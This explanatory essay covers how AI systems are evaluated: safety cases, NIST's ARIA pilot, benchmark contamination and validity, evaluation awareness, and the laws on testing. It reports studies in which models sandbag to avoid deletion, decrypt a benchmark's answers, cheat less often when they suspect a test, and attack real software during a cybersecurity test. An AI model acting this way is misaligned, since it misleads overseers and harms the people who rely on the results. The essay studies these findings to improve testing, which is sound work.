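A safety case brings the evidence together in a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to one. Its section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The section also lists limitations, including that models may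 recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Setting out an argument this way lets critics challenge a specific step. It also shows where the conclusion depends on several claims all being true. If a safety case needs three independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is about 86%.

Someone with no stake in the argument needs to review it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine its reasoning but had little way to check the underlying evidence. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, although it redacted nothing.

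### NIST's ARIA pilot

The American standards agency NIST has tried combining three levels of testing in a programme called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Under its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing confirms claimed capabilities, red-teaming stress-tests the application, and field testing investigates how people use it. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025), by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips.

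NIST chose these trivial-sounding tasks as safe substitutes for serious problems. A spoiler stands for private or dangerous information, and an invented landmark stands for any false statement that a model makes with confidence. An application could break the rules by releasing something forbidden or by withholding something allowed, so a chatbot that refused to discuss television at all would also fail.

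The instructions in NIST (2025) show how the levels differ for the meal planner:

- For model testing, a script of eight prompts asks for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, then adds conditions such as a nut allergy or coeliac disease.
- In red-teaming, people try to get recipes containing ingredients that the user can't eat.
- In field testing, people plan a meal around their own diet for as long as they like, then fill in a questionnaire.

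Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations. NIST combined their labels with the testers' questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. It published one example for each task.

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications because they did different tasks. The level with the worst result differs from row to row. The trip planner would have seemed nearly faultless to someone who saw only the scripted prompts, and the field test alone would not have shown the meal planner's trouble with the script. In each example the overall score equals the worst of the three, so a good result at one level can't hide a bad one at another.

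The pilot was too small to prove that all three levels are always necessary. The meal planner's 6.30 comes from a script of only eight prompts, and NIST says it is still working on how to capture uncertainty in the scores. Scoring was also hard. In 111 of 741 judgements made before calibration, annotators couldn't determine whether an application had broken a rule. The city would probably have similar trouble identifying a "serious error" until its caseworkers had practised on some examples.

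In September 2026 NIST published a manual to help others plan evaluations in the style of ARIA. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's goals.

### When the answers leak

Structured tests can fail as badly as demos, and an exact score can make the failure harder to notice. One cause is contamination, where the model was trained on the test questions or close variants of them. A high score may then reflect memorization rather than ability.

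*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse when other researchers gave them new problems of the same kind, probably because contamination, the presence of test problems in training data, had raised the original scores. This can happen without cheating, because developers train on much of the public web. Even without contamination, years of choosing methods that do well on one benchmark can produce models that do better on it than on similar problems.

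Models that search the web can find a test's answers while taking it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information online. The test's answers had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and public software pages, where a model could come across them while searching. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the protected answers, which took a different skill from the one the test was supposed to measure.

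Test makers can keep some questions secret, write new ones regularly or generate them by computer. They can also add a "canary string", an unusual piece of text that helps developers filter the test out of training data and helps testers notice if it was left in. The string only works if developers look for it. Secret tests are also harder for outsiders to check.

The city's questions come from private records, so the chatbot is less likely to have been trained on them. But running the test sends them to the vendor's computers, so the contract should forbid the vendor from training on them. The city should also replace the random questions once the vendor has seen which ones the chatbot failed. Otherwise the vendor could correct those answers without fixing the same fault in others.

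### Benchmarks that measure something else

A secret, well-scored test can still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* reviews 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences for construct validity, which is how well a test represents the ability it is meant to measure. Twenty-nine experts recorded each benchmark's definition of that ability, choice of tasks, scoring method and interpretation of results. Nearly every benchmark had a weakness in at least one of these areas.

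Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so many published differences may be noise. About 78% defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions covered ideas that experts disagree about, such as harmlessness. In 12% of the benchmarks, all the questions were chosen because the data were easy to get, and in another 27%, some were.

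Taking test questions from a convenient source can distort the result in ways a buyer wouldn't guess. The review gives the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles awkward numbers. A benefits test taken from a training manual could have the same flaw if everyone in the manual's examples earns a round sum each month.

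These figures describe research benchmarks published up to 2024 and leave out many that companies built for themselves. The coding also took judgement, and when two experts independently coded a sample of 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate. But the counts of statistical tests and real-world tasks are low enough that a few disputed cases wouldn't change the conclusion.

The review's remedy is an eight-part checklist that includes defining the ability, sampling the tasks properly and studying the errors. Studying the errors is probably the most useful step for a small organisation. If the chatbot fails mainly because its answers aren't in the format the test requires, the score is measuring formatting. Another check is whether scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability but not with scores on tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*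 (2026) adapts this idea from psychology and applies it to 56 benchmarks. NIST has also issued guidance on the statistics of benchmark results, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*.

### Weak elicitation

A test can also make a system look less capable than it is. The testers may write poor prompts, withhold a tool or give up after one attempt, as Hofstadter's questions to GPT-3 showed. GSM8K scores can depend on whether the model has a calculator. *Measuring what Matters* cites a study in which the highest scores came from answers that the model rarely produced, so one attempt would probably not have shown that the model could do those tasks.

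How hard testers should work to draw out a model's abilities depends on the decision. For the benefits chatbot, they should use the vendor's final settings and residents' own words, because residents won't benefit from a prompt they would never write. To judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon, they should use the best prompts and tools they can find, since an attacker may have months to do the same. They can also train a copy of the model on the task to see whether this brings out an ability that prompts didn't. In either case, the report should say what the testers tried, because "the model could not do it" may only mean that they stopped too early.

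More effort may not help if a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. This is good evidence that models can sandbag, but it doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary tests.

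### Models that suspect a test

To sandbag, a model must realise it is being tested, and current models often consider the possibility. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

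Given this figure, good behaviour in those tests is weaker evidence than it would be from a model that didn't suspect it was being tested. The figure doesn't show that the model was sure, or that it behaved differently because of its suspicion. A model that suspected a test in every conversation, including real ones, might behave the same way everywhere.

Testers can't rely on a model to disclose that it suspects it is being tested. IAPS cites the institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

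The effect on behaviour seems to vary a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models on just one task, which had a tempting shortcut that would count as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). peralice describes these results as very tentative.

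*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. When the stated purpose was false, results moved the opposite way. The models with the largest gaps also guessed the purpose wrongly most often.

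The two findings may be compatible, because the sentence that changed Fable's behaviour also revealed what the benchmark measured. A model that wrongly guesses that a test is about finishing the task quickly might ignore a warning. A safety test can therefore make a system look either better or worse than it would be in use, and a buyer can't correct for the error without knowing its direction.

Developers don't always publish how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2. A judge model scored each transcript using evidence about Mythos 5.2's internal states, and in 43% of transcripts it linked awareness of the test to a particular choice Mythos 5.2 made. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little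 or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Researchers can check whether a model's suspicion of a test affects its behaviour by identifying the internal activity that accompanies the suspicion, suppressing it and running the test again. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. Outside testers need access to a model's internals to do this, and Apollo Research (2026), where Hobbhahn works, argues that they should have it. The method is imperfect because suppressing one idea inside a model could also disturb others.

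Another approach is to make the test more like real use. When Williams and colleagues had new models continue real ChatGPT conversations, the models suspected a test about as rarely as they did in actual use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. The method is harder to apply to agents, because someone has to simulate the files and websites they would act on. Most of the largest errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Outsiders can use public conversations instead of a company's private logs, but their forecasts are less accurate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this kind of simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains where each method falls short.

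Testers also have to decide how to count bad behaviour from a model that thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a cybersecurity test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

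The city can make its test hard for the chatbot to recognise by sending real messages from residents through the public chat page over several weeks, mixed with the pilot's ordinary traffic, instead of submitting 315 neat questions in one afternoon. It can then check the test results against the first stage of the release. If caseworkers find serious errors in real conversations far more often than the test led them to expect, either the test questions were unrepresentative or the chatbot behaved differently during the test. The city should stop the release before investigating which explanation is right.

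## What laws and developers require, and what they could require

An American city could probably skip all of these tests and open its benefits chatbot after one good demo without breaking any of the AI laws that get the most attention. The newest American laws deal with whether the most powerful models could help cause a catastrophe. Other rules cover whether an ordinary product works, but they apply to fairly few uses, and the main European ones don't take effect until December 2027.

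### Laws about catastrophic risk

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws, which share a definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of several listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. The definition would not cover a chatbot that wrongly turned away 10,000 families.

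Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to publish details of a new model by the time it deploys it, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but they do not have to publish how often the model gives wrong answers.

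None of the three laws sets a method, sample size or pass mark for the assessments. In principle, a developer could comply by writing a framework under which a few experts talk to each new model for an afternoon, and then following it. The laws don't forbid relying on such an informal demo, so they depend on public scrutiny to prevent it. The developer would have to publish its framework, which New York requires it to describe "in detail", and publishing such a weak plan would be embarrassing. Leading developers do much more than this.

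Earlier drafts of the California and New York laws were stricter. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a draft of the California law would have made large developers describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and hire outside auditors every year from 2030. Neither requirement became law in that form. New York also dropped an audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

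Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

Cooley (2026) sees audits as a possible next phase of regulation, in which outsiders verify what companies previously only disclosed. This is partly right, since the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. But if the developer's framework calls for a weak test, the auditor may simply find that the company ran that test as promised. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers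 may lack audit experience or independence.

Auditors could have to do more under the White House accord of September 2026, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it calls for an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's controls are working. That is harder to assess than whether the company followed its own policy. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

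By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, so an auditor may start work before there is a standard to audit against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

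The European Union asks for more testing. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to draw out a model's abilities fully, to guard against models that hide what they can do, and in most cases to bring in independent evaluators. An informal demo would fall far short of these terms. The chapter again covers very large risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a benefits office can learn almost nothing from compliance with the code about how the model counts a brother's wages.

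### What developers promise and who checks

The American laws rely heavily on developers' own frameworks, so what they require in practice depends largely on what developers write. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is fairly typical, sets "High" and "Critical" capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework similarly ties extra precautions to "critical capability levels".

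Developers report the results in system cards, the long documents they publish with new models. A system card usually contains benchmark scores and the results of red-teaming and dangerous-capability tests, and sometimes includes findings from outside testers. In New York and Illinois, it can also serve as the transparency report required by law.

A buyer learns far more from a good system card than from a demo, but mostly about the model the developer tested. The city is buying a product that combines that model with a vendor's instructions, benefit rules and a chat page. The developer also decides what the card includes. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, for example, left readers unsure whether suspecting a test made the model behave better or worse.

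Developers mostly control outside checks of these documents. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research have tested models or reviewed safety arguments with the developers' cooperation, and METR had little way to check the evidence behind Anthropic's Risk Report. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up government review of new frontier models, and Fortune (2026) describes this review as a voluntary collaboration. New York's legislators concluded that voluntary publication had not been enough, writing in the findings of the New York State Senate bill that some developers do not provide consistent and sufficient information.

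### Rules about whether a product works

For high-risk systems, the AI Act comes close to requiring a structured evaluation. Developers must test such a system before they sell it, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. The instructions must state its accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. A demo would clearly fail this standard. However, the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no minimum figure, and developers of most stand-alone systems assess their own compliance. A company could therefore set a lenient threshold and judge for itself whether its system meets it, although regulators can demand the paperwork.

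These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, partly because the technical standards developers would need were not ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for hiring, education and access to essential services. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, which also describes a grace period for some systems already on the market. The amendment also gave the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

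The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that the delay does not cover the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. A European city must therefore already disclose that its chatbot is an AI, but it doesn't yet need to know how often the chatbot is wrong.

Even after 2027, the high-risk rules might not apply to that chatbot. They cover systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential benefits. A chatbot that only explains the benefit rules is probably not covered, but one that tells a mother whether she qualifies may be. Under draft EU guidance that Paul, Weiss describes, the vendor of a general-purpose system can also avoid the high-risk duties if its documents, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses. A city that used the system to assess eligibility anyway could then take on the developer's legal duties, and it would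 be poorly prepared to meet them if it had seen only one demo.

American federal agencies work under a 2025 memo, M-25-21, from OMB, the White House budget office. The National Law Review reports that it covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before deployment in a way that simulates expected real-world outcomes, according to Winston & Strawn, who note that patient diagnosis and treatment count as high-impact by default. An agency that can't properly reduce the risks must stop using the system. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that agencies had a year to document that they comply and must publicly disclose any waivers.

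An unplanned chat would not satisfy the memo, but a fairly weak test might. When an agency has no access to a vendor's code, model or data, the memo lets it test by sending queries and observing the outputs. This is sensible because most buyers have no other way to test, and the city's 315-case test uses the same method. But the memo does not specify how many queries are needed or who should choose them. It also binds only federal agencies. A companion memo covers what those agencies buy. The IAPP reports that both memos keep much of the previous administration's approach, which suggests that these requirements have support in both parties.

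The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not accept isolated case reports, "random experience" or unsubstantiated opinions as proof that a medical device is safe and effective, but it may use them to identify a device whose safety is in doubt. The same distinction works well for informal demos, which can justify investigating a system but are weak grounds for approving it. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI similarly promised that testers' unease could block a release.

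In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Before the trial, the maker set targets of 85% for detecting the disease and 82.5% for correctly clearing people without it. The trial enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, and the system achieved about 87% and 90%. Clinic staff operated the system, so the trial measured how it worked with its intended users.

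Most AI devices have had an easier path. A maker can often obtain clearance by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) found that 126 of 130 AI devices had been tested only in retrospective studies, which use data collected earlier. Such studies are much better evidence than a demo, but they do not show what happens when a nurse uses the device on a busy morning.

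The FDA also expects makers to watch people use a device if a mistake could cause serious harm, with at least 15 participants from each group of users. Fifteen people are enough to reveal a confusing screen but too few to measure a failure rate, since 15 flawless sessions would still leave open a rate of up to 18%.

Whether medical device law applies to a product generally depends on what its maker intends it for. A company that sells a general chatbot and tells people not to use it for diagnosis can usually avoid regulation as a medical device, even though millions of people will describe their symptoms to the chatbot.

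### Where a demo is still enough

The table summarises whether an informal demo would satisfy each set of rules.

| Rules | Main date | What they cover | Would a demo do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Only if the developer's published framework allowed it |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Catastrophic risk | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework and audits from 2028 | Catastrophic risk | As in California, but an auditor would report on it |
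| White House accord | Auditors by 31 December 2026 | Frontier models | No test standard yet |
| EU rules for the most capable models | In force | Very large risks | No |
| EU high-risk rules | December 2027 or August 2028 | Hiring, education, benefit eligibility and similar uses | No |
| OMB memo | April 2025 | Federal agencies' high-impact AI | No, but a weak test might |
| FDA device rules | Long-standing | Products sold for medical use | No |

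Many purchases are not in this table. A shop buying a customer service chatbot, a school buying a homework tutor or an American city buying a benefits guide can often decide from a demo alone, unless a local rule or its own purchasing policy requires more. General laws on discrimination, privacy and negligence still apply, but they are mostly used after something has gone wrong.

Consumer law is similar. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that tests on general text had found an accuracy of 53%. A company that advertises a number therefore needs evidence for it. But if a salesperson only shows a chatbot answering five questions well, the company may not have made a false claim that regulators could punish.

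### A minimum standard

A buyer such as a city can make a test a condition of its tender without waiting for legislation, just as it already requires security documents. Each requirement below would correct a particular weakness of the informal demo.

| Requirement | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| The buyer draws cases from real requests | The seller prepares the questions |
| Scorers use a written guide and don't know which system they are scoring | Style, brand and hope influence the marks |
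| The report gives failure rates with their uncertainty | A few good answers seem to prove reliability |
| Testers run each case several times in new conversations | One good answer may be luck |
| Intended users try the system in a pilot | Experts ask clearer questions and notice more mistakes |
| The vendor publishes all results, including failed attempts | The buyer sees only the successes |
| The vendor reports serious errors after launch | Rare failures and new versions escape the first test |

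If a buyer can do only one of these, it should probably choose the cases itself. That takes little effort and removes the seller's biggest advantage. Publication is of little use if vendors can leave the form blank, as many did with the fact sheets for American governments, so the tender should treat a missing figure as a failed requirement. Incident reports would be especially useful if shared across customers. If a vendor learns in one city that its chatbot miscounts a second job, every other city using it should hear about the problem within days.

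The amount of evidence needed to deploy an AI system should depend on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could undo it. A demo is enough for a tool that drafts an office newsletter, as long as the staff who will use it pick the prompts. They will read every draft before it goes out, and they can cancel the subscription.

For a tool that answers routine questions from the public, 60 real cases would be a reasonable minimum. If two people each spend five minutes scoring every answer, that is ten hours of work in total. A run without a serious error would rule out error rates above about 5%. Even a very good system, with a serious error in one answer out of 200, would have only a 74% chance of finishing the test without one, so the buyer should decide in advance what to do after a single error.

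The benefits chatbot can cost families money they need, so it should go through the full plan of 315 cases, separate samples for small groups, a pilot and a staged release. A system that itself refuses benefits or recommends treatment should also have to perform well against current practice in a controlled trial, scored by people the vendor does not employ.

Frontier models need a different kind of evidence for catastrophic risk, because an average failure rate is a poor measure of what a determined attacker could achieve. A law could require testers to try as hard as such an attacker would. It could leave the details open and require auditors to judge both whether the company ran the tests and whether the tests were good enough.

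### Gradual release or proof beforehand

Many developers think society learns more if they release systems step by step than if they have to provide proof first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) for a tight loop of rapid learning and careful iteration, partly because people and institutions need time to adapt. Good evidence supports some of this. The public learned of Bing's strange long conversations only once many people were using it, and the simulated patients in the British medical trial were a poor substitute for real ones.

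But a system's owner learns from a release only if somebody measures the results. After more than two years of public use, it was still unclear how often New York's MyCity chatbot was wrong, and the early warning from India about Bing apparently didn't reach the right people. Residents who use an experimental chatbot also take a risk they may not know about.

Delay has victims too. Suppose a good benefits chatbot would help 200 extra families a month to claim, a bad one would lead 100 families a month to give up, and testing takes two months. If the city launches at once and needs a year to notice a bad chatbot, 1,200 families lose out. If it tests first and the chatbot was good all along, 400 families miss out on help. With a probability q that the chatbot is bad, testing first is better when

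1,200q > 400(1 − q),

which means when q is above 25%. If the city checks random conversations and would notice a bad chatbot within a month, an immediate launch would harm only 100 families, and testing first would be better only when q is above 80%.

So the better a city is at noticing and stopping failures, the less proof it needs beforehand. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the test is always right and that both kinds of loss are equally bad. The calculation also doesn't apply to irreversible harm. A developer can withdraw a flattering chatbot in a day, but it can't recall a model whose weights people have downloaded or undo an attack that a model helped plan.

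National politicians worry about delay too. Fortune reports that Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the June order because he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead over China. A longer government review might also have seemed too burdensome in such a competitive industry. These concerns apply much less to a city's chatbot, since testing it for two months in one benefits office would hardly affect America's lead.

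Cost is a more serious objection there. The American frontier laws exempt small companies from most duties, but a test of 315 cases takes the same work whether the vendor has five employees or 50,000. If vendors had to pay for a new test for every customer, small firms might give up on public contracts. Buyers could reduce the burden by supplying the cases and scorers. If twenty cities shared the full plan's 105 hours of scoring, each would spend about five hours, plus some time on questions about local rules. A shared test might also help a small firm with a good product, because it would no longer have to outperform a larger rival's sales team.

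Critics also say that any test written into law will soon be out of date, and that vendors will learn to pass it. This is a good argument against requiring a score on a named benchmark, but a weaker one against requiring a method, such as drawing new cases from recent requests every time the vendor changes the model. If a vendor prepares for such a test by making its system better at answering residents' questions, the city gets what it wanted. Methods take time to agree on, though, as the missing European standards show, and a vague requirement lets each company pick the test it expects to pass. A law could avoid some of these problems by requiring only that the seller not choose the cases, that someone set the pass mark before seeing the results, and that the report state how many cases there were and how many the system got wrong.
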